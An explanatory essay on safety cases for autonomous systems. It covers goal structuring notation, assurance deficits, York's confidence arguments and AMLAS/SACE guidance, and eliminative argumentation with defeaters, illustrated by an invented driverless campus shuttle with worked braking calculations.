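# Assurance deficits in safety cases for autonomous systems

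## What a safety case is and three ways its top claim fails

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, as do makers of military aircraft and drug infusion pumps. Developers of driverless vehicles now write them too. The top claim is the overall statement that the argument is meant to establish, for example that a vehicle is acceptably safe on its route. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for an argument of the same form about any property, such as security or reliability.

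The word "acceptably" is there because nobody can achieve absolute safety. Kelly (2003) explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that the developer has to convince someone that the system is safe enough by some notion of tolerable risk. The environment is there because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong use, and Kelly gives the example of trying to argue that a house-brick is safe. For an autonomous system, engineers call the stated limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed to work in.

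The practice developed largely in Britain, much of it in response to accidents. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces it to the nuclear industry, which began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957 and was legally required to do so by legislation of 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, wrote that the explosion profoundly influenced how Britain dealt with major hazards on land. Offshore, an older permit system remained in place until 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha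 platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. HSE dates the start of the resulting regulations to 31 May 1993. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes after Piper Alpha.

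### How the notation draws an argument

Early safety cases were prose reports, and readers had trouble finding the argument in them. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of industrial cases, describes hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables with little explanation of how they bore on the safety objectives. He writes that evidence is unexplained without an argument, just as an argument is unfounded without evidence. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York responded to this problem by developing the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram.

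SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), the work of volunteers in the Safety-Critical Systems Club, fixes the symbols:

| Element | Symbol | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Claim ("goal") | Rectangle | A statement that is true or false, such as "Hazard 1 is under control" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the author gets from a claim to its sub-claims, such as "argue over each hazard" |
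| Evidence ("solution") | Circle | A reference to a test report, analysis or record |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the meaning or reach of a claim, such as the hazard list |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a claim or strategy |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The author starts from the top claim and breaks claims into sub-claims (decomposition) until each branch ends in leaf evidence. Kelly gives the example of an industrial press whose control logic is supposed to be free of faults. One branch includes the sub-claim that the press can close unintentionally, past its point of no return, only if a component fails. That branch ends in a fault-tree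 analysis and a set of tests aimed at that hazard.

An author who draws two sub-claims under a claim asserts that together they are enough to establish it. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim and is not repeated there. These conventions keep diagrams small but make weak points easy to miss. SCSC states plainly that drawing an argument does not establish its truth. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) repeats the warning and lists new symbols that let a reviewer record a challenge to any element and cross out an element that has failed.

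### Support without proof

In a deductive step, the claim must be true if its sub-claims are. In an inductive step, the sub-claims give strong reason to believe the claim, but it could still be false. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues write in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that safety cases mix the two and that inductive steps usually dominate.

Their worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump, has steps of both sorts. One step divides doses of insulin into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Every dose must fall into one group or the other, so the step is close to a tautology, although they point out that the definitions may not make clear which group a dose belongs to if an attacker triggers it over Bluetooth. A higher step argues that the pump is safe because its designers have dealt with low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection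 and allergic reaction. All five sub-claims can be true and the pump can still harm a patient in some other way.

A reader of a safety case can therefore doubt whether each sub-claim is true and whether the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. Rushby would like to remove the second doubt. He proposes that every step from sub-claims to a claim should be deductive, so that the only uncertainty left is whether the evidence supports the lowest claims. Reviewers would then have a clear question to ask of each step, whereas inductive arguments, as he notes, have no generally accepted measure of strength. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible. In the pump example, the author can make the hazard step deductive only by adding a sub-claim that no other hazards exist, and somebody then has to find evidence for that. This makes the doubt easier to see,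 which is useful, but doesn't remove it.

Hawkins and colleagues use the term assurance deficit for "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". Every real safety case has some. The definition concerns what people know about the system, not how it behaves. A claim with a serious deficit is unsupported but may still be true. A claim is false if the system does not behave as claimed, however much evidence supports it.

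Their example is a piece of software for which nobody has run a control-flow analysis, which would reveal an infinite loop. This leaves an assurance deficit in the claim that the program always returns a value. Running the analysis would either support the claim or, if it found a loop, provide counter-evidence, meaning evidence that the claim is false. Identifying the deficit shows a reviewer where counter-evidence might turn up, which narrows a search that would otherwise have no natural limit.

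### Three gaps in the case for a campus shuttle

An invented example is a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a university campus at up to 25 km/h, day and night, all year. It has to stop for pedestrians, whom it detects at a distance of 15 m. A much simplified safety case for it might look like this.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus route |
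| Context | Speeds up to 25 km/h; day and night; all seasons |
| Strategy | Argue over every hazard in the hazard list |
| Hazard list (context) | Hitting a pedestrian; a passenger's fall under hard braking; a battery fire |
| Sub-claim for the pedestrian hazard | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its path |
| Detection claim, one level down | The detector finds the pedestrian at 15 m |
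| Leaf evidence for detection | Detector test reports |
| Braking claim, one level down | The shuttle stops from 25 km/h in less than 15 m |
| Leaf evidence for braking | Brake test reports from dry asphalt; a stopping-distance calculation |
| Assumption | The brakes slow the shuttle at 4 m/s² everywhere on the route |

Even if the branches for falls and fires are equally well organized and every report is accurate, the top claim is still in doubt, for reasons that arise at different levels of the argument.

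Start with the detector. Engineers ran every test by day, and the shuttle also runs at night. This is weak leaf evidence, and what makes it weak is the claim above it. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argue that one can judge whether evidence is sufficient only by its capability to address a specific, explicit claim. The shuttle's reports are good evidence that the detector works in daylight and close to no evidence that it works in the dark. (How many tests would be enough, even in daylight, is a statistical problem of its own.)

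Hawkins and colleagues ask whether each item of evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate to the claim. A test report is less trustworthy if testers depart from the procedure or test the wrong version of the software, or if the results are corrupted before analysis. Test cases that fail to capture the safety requirement are a problem of appropriateness, and so are the daytime tests. An auditor has to compare the shuttle's reports with the timetable to find this problem, because checking the reports line by line will reveal nothing wrong.

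The detection claim has no support for the hours of darkness. The claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians depends on both detection and braking, so it is also unsupported for those hours, however good the brakes are. The strategy requires every listed hazard to be under control, and the context of the top claim includes night service, so the top claim is unsupported at night. It may still be true, because the detector may work well in the dark. If night tests later show that the detector misses people, counter-evidence will replace the gap. Either way, the daytime support is unaffected, and as far as this gap is concerned, the university could honestly make the narrower claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe by day.

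A safety case can also fail because its hazard list is incomplete. For example, a passenger gets off, the door closes on the hem of their coat, and the shuttle moves away, but the list does not include this event. This is an incomplete decomposition. No test report is misleading and every sub-claim is true, but together the sub-claims do not establish the top claim. The argument fails at its top step, from "every hazard on the list is under control" to "the shuttle is acceptably safe". More evidence for the sub-claims, such as further night tests of the pedestrian detector, cannot repair that step because it does not address the trapped coat.

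Whether the top claim is false now depends on the door's sensor. If the sensor happens to register thin cloth and keeps the shuttle from moving, the claim holds for this hazard by luck, without any support from the safety case. If it doesn't, the shuttle can drag someone along the road. The insulin pump example has the same vulnerability, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that a single missing hazard might invalidate its safety claim. A missing hazard is also harder to notice than the missing night tests. Anyone who reads both the timetable and the test log can see that the night tests are missing, but nothing in the shuttle's file mentions coats.

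The last gap is in the brakes. The stopping distance *d* is the distance that the shuttle covers before the brakes act plus the distance that it covers while they slow it:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 25 km/h the shuttle moves at 6.94 m/s, and with a reaction time of 0.5 s it travels 3.5 m before it begins to slow. Braking at the assumed 4 m/s², it needs another 6.0 m to stop. The total is 9.5 m, which leaves 5.5 m between the shuttle and a pedestrian at 15 m.

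In autumn, the shuttle can brake at only 2 m/s² on wet leaves. The braking part of the distance doubles to 12.1 m and the total rises to 15.5 m (the figures are rounded). The shuttle reaches the pedestrian while still moving at about 1.5 m/s, roughly walking pace. A collision at that speed may well do little harm, but the shuttle was supposed to stop. This is a violated assumption. The braking claim is false on wet leaves, so the claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians is false there too, and one of the listed hazards is not under control. Since the context of the top claim includes all seasons, the top claim also fails. It is false rather than just unsupported, because the calculation yields a collision.

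Every test report is still true. The brakes achieved 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, and the detector picked up the pedestrian at 15 m. The reasoning is also valid, because a shuttle that stops in 9.5 m stops short of someone 15 m away. That step would satisfy Rushby's demand for deductive steps, but this would not have protected the pedestrian, because a valid step can rest on a false premise. His scheme would have to catch the error in the evidence for the 4 m/s².

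A claim can still hold when one of its assumptions is violated. On a damp road where the shuttle decelerates at 3 m/s², the assumption is false, yet the shuttle stops in 11.5 m. The claim fails only below about 2.1 m/s², so the assumed figure could be nearly twice the true one before anyone came to harm. An operator could run the shuttle through many wet weeks without an incident and without learning how small the margin was.

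Whether a flaw counts as an incomplete decomposition or a violated assumption depends partly on how the safety case is drawn. SCSC's sample diagram includes the assumption that all hazards have been identified. In a shuttle case drawn that way, the trapped coat would violate an assumption. Rushby also finds little logical difference between an assumption and any other sub-claim, since the claim above needs all of them to be true. The distinction is still useful in practice. The danger from the door existed on the shuttle's first day, and a more thorough search for hazards could have found it, whereas the 4 m/s² figure may have been correct throughout testing and become wrong in October.

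### When another line of argument covers a gap

Some deficits matter much less than others. Hawkins and colleagues assess a deficit that remains after all reasonable work by how likely it is that counter-evidence exists and how sensitive the rest of the argument is to the deficit. In their insulin pump case, the engineers rely on a design document written in a commercial word processor, which might have corrupted it. This deficit matters little because there are no reports of such a defect, and the engineers also test and analyse the pump as built, which would expose an error in the document.

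The shuttle's night-time gap can shrink in the same way. Suppose the shuttle also has a thermal camera that can trigger the brakes without the main detector, and engineers have found in night tests that the camera detects pedestrians at 15 m. The claim that the shuttle detects people in the dark now has support that does not depend on the daytime reports. The tests add no evidence about the main detector, so the deficit is as large as before, but the top claim depends far less on that detector.

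On wet leaves the camera does not help, because both detectors act through the same brakes and both lines of argument assume the same deceleration of 4 m/s². The shuttle hits the pedestrian even though both detectors work. Hawkins and colleagues warn that several lines of argument may share an underlying deficit, much as redundant machines may share a power supply. A reviewer who only counts the lines will overrate such a case. The shuttle needs a safeguard against weak braking that does not rely on the assumed grip. A lower speed limit in autumn would provide one, since from 20 km/h the shuttle stops in 10.5 m even at 2 m/s².

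Protecting against a trapped coat requires a safeguard that does not depend on the hazard list. A remote attendant who checks a camera image of the door before each departure would provide some protection, because the attendant can react to hazards that no engineer listed. It is hard to say how much, because an attendant who has watched ten thousand uneventful departures may not look very closely at the next one.

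Engineers and researchers broadly accept that such gaps are unavoidable, but they differ over what to do about them. Hawkins and colleagues want safety case writers to name every gap and justify the remaining doubt in a separate confidence argument, linked to individual steps of the safety argument at "assurance claim points". Others accept a claim only when its defeaters have been answered, a defeater being a specific reason why a claim, an inference or an item of evidence may fail. Supporters of quantification want to calculate confidence in the top claim from the strength of the evidence, using tools such as Bayesian belief networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. A more empirical camp holds that a safety case needs testing against operation, where measurements on the real system can show that a claim is false or that an assumption no longer holds. Critics object that people who set out to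 argue that a system is safe tend to confirm what they already believe, whatever method they use to present the argument.

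## The view that every gap should be named and the remaining doubt justified

Engineers could test an autonomous shuttle for years and still have doubts about its safety case. Researchers at the University of York regard this as normal. They want developers to search deliberately for assurance deficits, rank them by how much they could damage the argument, reduce the serious ones and explain in writing why the rest are tolerable. Developers can then write in the safety case that nobody has tested the shuttle's detector at night, provided they deal with that gap or show why it doesn't matter.

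### A separate argument about confidence

In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed that a safety case should consist of two linked arguments, which together they call an assured safety argument. The safety argument deals only with hazards and what controls them, so it would include a claim such as "The shuttle stops in less than 15 m". "The test engineers were qualified" goes into the confidence argument, because the engineers' qualifications are a reason to believe the brake tests but do not themselves control a hazard.

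Most safety cases mix the argument that the system is safe with the reasons for trusting that argument. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to writers including anything that might have some bearing on safety, which could be almost anything. As a result, the safety case grows, necessary parts go missing unnoticed, and reviewers struggle to see which parts explain how a hazard is controlled.

The author links the two arguments by drawing a small black square, called an assurance claim point, on a line of the diagram. The line may run from a claim to its sub-claims (an inference), to a context box or assumption, or to an item of evidence. At the shuttle's top step, the author would have to explain why controlling the listed hazards is enough to make the shuttle acceptably safe. At the hazard list, the author would have to explain why this is the right list for this campus, and at the detector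 reports, why they support the detection claim.

Each of these explanations has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the step, that the author has identified the deficits in it, and that the remaining deficits are no cause for concern. For evidence, the author has to give one such explanation for its trustworthiness and another for its appropriateness. Hawkins and colleagues insist on both because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. A developer can use procedures and version numbers to show that a test report is free from flaws, and may be tempted to stop there, as the shuttle's developer might be with the daytime reports.

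To accept a deficit, the author needs to show only that counter-evidence is unlikely or that the argument is not sensitive to the deficit. This rule is rather lenient. An engineer who drew up the shuttle's brake figures in July might sincerely think the brakes are unlikely to achieve less than 4 m/s². That judgement alone could be enough to accept the deficit, even though the whole pedestrian branch of the argument depends on the figure. It would be safer to require both conditions wherever a claim has no backup.

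### Searching an argument with guidewords

Authors can only justify the deficits they have found. To find them, York's researchers borrow a technique from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A HAZOP team combines a design intention, such as "coolant flows to the reactor", with guidewords like "none", "less", "part of" and "other than". The team then works out the possible causes and consequences of each resulting deviation.

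The York method applies the guidewords to the writing of the argument itself. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) restates Kelly's six steps for writing it. For the shuttle, the search might go like this.

| Step | Guideword | Deviation in the shuttle's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Other than | The claim concerns people standing in the path, but a child may run into it |
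| Define the terms of the claim | None | Nobody has defined "acceptably safe" |
| Choose a strategy | Part of | The author argues over hazards on the route and forgets towing and charging |
| Define the basis of the strategy | Part of | The hazard list omits the trapped coat |
| Break the claim into sub-claims | None | No sub-claim covers the signal from the detector to the brakes |
| Cite evidence | Other than | The reports come from daytime tests, but the claim includes the night |

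The guideword "less", applied to the assumed 4 m/s², leads almost directly to wet leaves. The coat is harder to find, because "part of" prompts the team to suspect that the hazard list is incomplete, but someone still has to think of a coat. That is more likely if the team includes a bus driver. The guidewords make the search of the argument systematic, but they do not supply knowledge of the world. They also produce many deviations that hardly matter, so the team needs a way to rank its findings.

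### Which gaps can stay

Researchers at York sort deficits into three classes, much as British regulators classify physical risks. An intolerable deficit could undermine the top claim so badly that no saving of money or time justifies leaving it in place. A developer may leave a tolerable deficit if the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. A broadly acceptable deficit has so little effect on the argument that it needs no detailed justification.

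The comparison of cost with impact follows the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Hawkins and colleagues say the effort spent on a deficit should reflect the risk associated with it. Experts judge how likely a chain of events is to make the assertion false, and how much this would damage the main safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can be expressed as a number, but they leave the task of quantifying it to others. They argue that, unless the evidence is purely statistical, someone must first reason in words about where the uncertainty comes from.

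Suppose that the tape measure in the shuttle's brake tests was wrong by 2 cm. The shuttle stops with 5.5 m to spare on dry asphalt, so this deficit is broadly acceptable. The missing night tests are intolerable while the shuttle runs at night, since they affect every hour of darkness and would take only a few nights to do. The possibility of hazards that nobody has thought of would also be intolerable before a thorough search with drivers, maintenance staff and accident records. After that search, it falls between broadly acceptable and intolerable. Another workshop might take as much effort as the last and reveal much less, so the developer can reasonably stop there and explain why.

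### Four remedies for a pump and a shuttle

Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce a deficit. Developers can change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup where they cannot show that the software is good enough. They can restrict operation to conditions they understand better. They can change the safety argument, for example by adding an independent source of evidence. They can also strengthen the confidence argument with more evidence, such as wider software tests.

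In the insulin pump example, one assurance claim point concerns the pump's design document, which the safety argument relies on as context. Besides possible corruption by the word processor, Hawkins and colleagues consider whether the engineers consulted the right version and whether a patient might alter the pump so that the document no longer describes it. They accept the doubt about alterations because patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would very probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm. The absence of reports is weak support, since a patient who has tampered with a pump has little reason to tell the manufacturer. The case for accepting the doubt depends mostly on the automatic checks, and a real safety case would need evidence of how often they catch an altered pump. Adding that evidence would be one of the four remedies.

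The shuttle can use all four. Engineers could change the design by fitting a sensor that detects wheel slip and lowers the top speed when grip is poor. A second sensor could keep the shuttle from moving while anything pulls on the closed door. That would protect the passenger with the trapped coat, and it would also cover cases that nobody listed, such as a dog whose lead is caught in the door.

Restricting operation is quicker. The operator could suspend night service until the engineers have tested the detector in the dark. This removes the deficit by giving up part of the claim, but students would lose their ride home at night. For the brakes, an autumn limit of 20 km/h would lower the deceleration the shuttle needs to stop in time from about 2.1 m/s² to about 1.3 m/s². The operator still wouldn't know exactly how slippery the leaves are, but that uncertainty would matter less.

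To change the argument, the author could replace the assumption of 4 m/s² with a claim that the brakes achieve at least 2.1 m/s² everywhere on the route in every season. Unlike an assumption, a claim needs support, which could come from brake tests and separate grip measurements by the campus road crew. Everyone who read the safety case would then see which figure matters, though the shuttle would be no safer.

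The remaining remedy is more evidence. Night tests may show that the detector works in the dark. A brake test on wet leaves would yield a deceleration of 2 m/s², which is counter-evidence. This result would remove the deficit by refuting the claim, and the engineers would have to change the design or restrict operation after all.

### From a pedestrian crossing to training data

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. York has published two guides with such methods. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, such as a pedestrian detector, and SACE covers a whole autonomous system, such as a driverless vehicle.

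A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so developers often leave its requirements implicit in the data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that this is risky for rare events such as accidents. The six stages of AMLAS are safety assurance scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. In each stage, developers do the work and then use the results to fill in a standard argument pattern.

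One of their running examples is a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. Given this operating context, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position when the vehicle is 50 m away. Developers must then define "correct position" in measurable terms. The model draws a box around each person in the image, and no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. In the examples, the model must also locate a feature to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across the expected range of lighting and for any pose.

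The examples do not explain where 0.93 comes from, and doubt about whether it is adequate is a separate assurance deficit. If every error were a missed pedestrian and errors were independent between images, the detector would miss the same person twice in a row about once in 200 times. But if it misses someone in one image because of a dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next image too. AMLAS requires developers to validate such figures through expert review or by simulating a system that meets the requirements and observing what happens in a range of scenarios. The simulation is informative only if the simulated detector performs no better than required.

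The next requirements concern the training data. For the model to work in changing light, developers need images from all times of day, taken in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights in the countryside and under street lamps in town. They also need a rule for which spot on the body to label as a pedestrian's position, because the model has to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. In the example, this spot is the edge of the body nearest the roadway.

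No data set covers everything. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Developers should record such empty combinations and explain why they are not a problem for the system. This applies York's position on assurance deficits to data. If several thousand combinations are empty, the explanation will have to cover large groups of them at once.

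In the guide's example of a test result, an unnamed image model is less accurate than expected and fails more often on images with bright sunlight. The developers go back to the data stage and collect more of these images. If the pedestrian detector failed in this way, it would expose a weakness in the data requirement, which lists sunlight among the lighting conditions but doesn't say how many images of each condition the model needs. A developer could have satisfied the requirement with a handful of sunny images.

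When the developers are satisfied with the model, independent engineers verify it on separate data. The people who gather this data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep the data secret from the developers. Otherwise the developers could find a model that handles those images but not similar ones. Finally, the developers integrate the component into the vehicle and test it there.

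*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency brake for pedestrians, reports that the AMLAS process involves 34 safety evidence artefacts. Even with a complete set, the AMLAS argument rests on the large assumption that the engineers of the whole vehicle gave the component the right requirements. A car with the shuttle's reaction time and dry-road braking could stop within 50 m at 60 km/h, but would need 57 m at 70 km/h. At the higher speed, the car would still hit the pedestrian even if the detector met its 50 m requirement perfectly.

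### The whole vehicle, inside and outside its limits

York expects the safety case for the whole system to support that assumption. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe eight stages, in a guide first issued in 2022:

1. Define the operating context and show that the definition is adequate.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
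3. Specify a safe operating concept, meaning how the system must behave to stay safe in its context.
4. Derive safety requirements from it.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Show that the system remains safe outside its operating context.
8. Verify the system.

Many of the argument patterns in SACE are confidence arguments attached to assurance claim points. Hawkins and colleagues say this reflects the importance of managing uncertainty in autonomous systems. For the hazard list, for example, developers must argue that they have identified the hazardous scenarios completely and correctly. The shuttle's case fails on this point because of the trapped coat.

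SACE also splits the top claim into safe operation within the defined context and safety outside it. Conventional safety cases often rely on a human operator to handle situations outside it. Suppose the shuttle's operating context specifies enough grip to decelerate at 2.1 m/s². Wet leaves are then outside the context, and the developer has to show that the shuttle recognises when it leaves the context and has a strategy for minimising the risk, such as slowing to walking pace. A shuttle that cannot measure grip would not meet this requirement. But the developer has to show this only if the definition of the operating context includes grip. If it mentions only rain, fog and snow, a dry morning after a wet night counts as normal operation, even if the leaves on the road are still wet.

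SACE assumes that somebody has an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", and its activities end before the system enters service.

### Authors who rank their own gaps

The people who find, rank and accept assurance deficits are usually those who would have to pay to remove them. A developer can calculate the cost of a night test fairly precisely but must estimate its benefit, and a pedestrian bears the consequences if the estimate is wrong. Even an honest author may overlook problems they would rather not find, which critics of safety cases call confirmation bias.

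Hawkins's method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* has six stages: develop the argument about risk, identify challenges to it, decide how to address them, implement those decisions, submit the safety case to independent review, and monitor and update it during the life of the system. After each level of decomposition, authors look for challenges and deal with them before they write the next level, so a problem can still influence the design.

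A challenge may contradict a claim directly, as a video of the shuttle hitting a pedestrian would. It may also weaken the support for a claim without showing the claim is false, as the night timetable weakens the support from the daytime detector reports. Hawkins offers five responses: rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor for counter-evidence in service. He wants authors to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the safety case, so his method is less demanding than Assurance 2.0, where a claim stands only when its defeaters have been answered.

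He uses the infusion pump again as an example. The pump as manufactured may differ from its design document, so the safety case's authors write a confidence argument about how engineers produce and review the document. Users may depart from the user's guide, so an "operational claim point" links this doubt to a separate argument about training and audits. Some of the evidence for that argument will not exist until patients have the pumps. The hazard log may be incomplete, so the authors defend the process behind it and set up a way for users to report new hazards. Experience with earlier pumps shows that the materials can cause allergic reactions, so the authors add that hazard to the log and a corresponding claim to the argument. Users may modify the pump, but tests before release show that it is tamper-proof. This answers the doubt better than the 2011 example did, because that example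 relied partly on the absence of reports.

The new example also omits a hazard. The pump's 2011 hazard list included electric shock, but the 2025 list does not. The 2025 list starts with low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and the challenge adds allergic reaction. The example is simplified and Hawkins does not claim that its list is complete, but its search for challenges did not turn up a hazard that was listed in the earlier paper.

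Independent reviewers may know of counter-evidence from other systems and may notice assumptions that the authors never wrote down. Their review answers the objection better than self-criticism does, because a reviewer from a regulator does not pay for the night tests. But Hawkins also counts as independent a colleague from the same company who did not work on the safety case, and that colleague may share the company's deadlines and its interest in a favourable verdict. He leaves testing the method on more complex systems and having independent developers assess it to future work, so there is as yet no evidence that authors who challenge themselves this way find more deficits than others do.

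### Large cases and shared flaws

Writing a confidence argument for every assertion soon becomes unmanageable. The two fragments of the 2011 pump argument contain ten assurance claim points, three on inferences and seven on context. Each inference needs three supporting claims. If each item of context needs six, as in the pattern for evidence, the author has to support 51 claims about confidence before breaking any down, and the fragments omit most of the pump's safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues report from early experience that separating the confidence argument from the core safety argument makes the safety argument smaller and clearer, but they do not claim that it reduces the total work.

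For large cases, they suggest prioritising the assertions behind the most important reductions in risk, and they warn authors to take care over omissions. This is sensible but somewhat circular, because authors often discover how much an assertion matters only when they examine it. A shuttle team with limited time would probably concentrate on the machine-learning detector, which is new and hard to understand. The brakes are old technology and the assumption about them takes up one small oval, so the team is likely to omit the braking figure, even though it doesn't hold on wet leaves.

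Separate lines of argument may also share a deficit, as when the arguments based on the shuttle's two detectors both depend on the same brakes. Hawkins and colleagues recommend examining the individual steps and then looking for common weaknesses in the overall confidence argument, but they give no procedure for this. One simple approach would be to list the assumptions and sources behind each line and see which appear more than once.

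In machine learning, the labels may be a shared source of error in training and testing. If the people who label images consistently mark pedestrians in the wrong place, the model learns the mistake and the tests count it as correct. The AMLAS guide cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images, first by majority vote and then by resolving their disagreements. With the second set of labels, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues recommend diverse data sources, expert checks on samples of the labels and, for critical systems, separate teams or organisations for development and verification. Separate teams will not help much if both use the same labelling instructions.

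## The view that a claim stands only when objections to it have been answered

A developer who follows the York method may leave an assurance deficit in place if removing it would cost too much for the benefit. Other researchers are stricter about objections that somebody has raised. In their view, a claim has no support until the developer has refuted each objection, changed the system to meet it, or recorded it as a residual doubt with a reason for accepting it. One unresolved objection about wet leaves would therefore suspend the claim that the shuttle is safe, however many test reports the safety case cites.

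### Confidence as the removal of doubts

In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 derided scientists for generalising from lists of favourable cases. Bacon thought that support for a general rule grows with the variety of circumstances in which the rule has held, and that a single counterexample overturns it. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have run their brake test on dry asphalt 100 times. Another 400 runs would give them a more precise figure for dry asphalt but no information about braking on leaves, which even one run on leaves would provide.

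In 2013, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University applied this reasoning to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction*. They saw no agreed way to explain how much confidence a case deserves, and proposed judging this by the doubts that the case eliminates. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a test report supports a claim only indirectly, by removing a reason to disbelieve it.

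They call the method eliminative argumentation, and they sort defeaters by what each one attacks.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The shuttle stops in less than 15 m, unless there are wet leaves on the road |
| Undermining | An item of evidence | The brake reports show 4 m/s², but the test shuttle had new tyres |
| Undercutting | An inference | If every listed hazard is under control, the shuttle is acceptably safe, unless the list omits a hazard |

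Sorting the objections is useful because different kinds need different repairs. Engineers can answer the doubt about tyres by repeating the test on worn ones, and the braking claim may still turn out to be true. If the leaves do lengthen the stopping distance, no further test will help, and somebody has to change the shuttle or its speed. The missing night tests are an undercutting problem, although they look like a problem with the evidence. The daytime reports are accurate, but they don't justify the inference from "it works by day" to "it works at all hours".

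A "confidence map" diagrams the result, showing whatever removes each defeater beneath that defeater. New defeaters may attack that in turn. One SEI example concerns software that is supposed to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. Part of the argument is that the code contains no errors, and the evidence for this includes a clean report from a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. Two undermining defeaters attack the report: the tool may be unable to detect some errors, and the engineers may not have run it on all the code.

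Raising and answering objections could go on forever, so the SEI researchers provide two marks that end a branch of the argument. "OK" means that an inference is a tautology, so there is nothing to challenge. "Assumed OK" means that, in the SEI's words, "positing a new doubt seems unproductive" to the author. A reviewer can and probably should challenge the second mark, since an author may use it out of fatigue.

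Engineers have used the method on real systems. The assurance case for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams is an eliminative argument. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification and reports that the method appears to make a case more honest, though this is the company's opinion of its own work. Auditors had also accepted the company's earlier cases, written without eliminative induction, so certification alone can't show that the company found anything with the new method that it had missed with the old ones.

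### A count that is not a probability

The SEI researchers grade a claim by writing *i*|*n*, where *n* is the number of defeaters at the ends of the branches below the claim and *i* is the number eliminated. If a claim about the shuttle has ten identified defeaters and seven have been eliminated, its grade is 7|10. This does not mean that the claim is 70 per cent likely to be true.

The grade, which gives the number of doubts answered out of the number listed, depends on how finely the author divides the doubts. Graydon quotes an SEI example in which two ways of listing defeaters yield 1|2 and 3|4 for the same claim and the same evidence, with one doubt remaining in both. The reliability example has the same problem. It requires 4,603 random test runs without a failure, to show with 99 per cent statistical certainty that the software fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. The runs are divided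 into a batch of 4,100 and another of 503, each with its own defeater. After a clean first batch, the grade for this part of the argument is 1|2. But software that fails once in 1,000 uses would survive 4,100 runs only 1.7 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 4,100), so the engineers already have 98.3 per cent certainty. If the last 503 runs are also clean, they raise the grade from 1|2 to 2|2 but the certainty by less than one percentage point.

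The grade also falls when somebody finds a new defeater. If a bus driver points out that a coat could get trapped, 7|10 becomes 7|11, although the shuttle is as safe as it was before. An author who thinks of one doubt and eliminates it gets 1|1, which looks better than the 19|20 of a colleague who examined more doubts.

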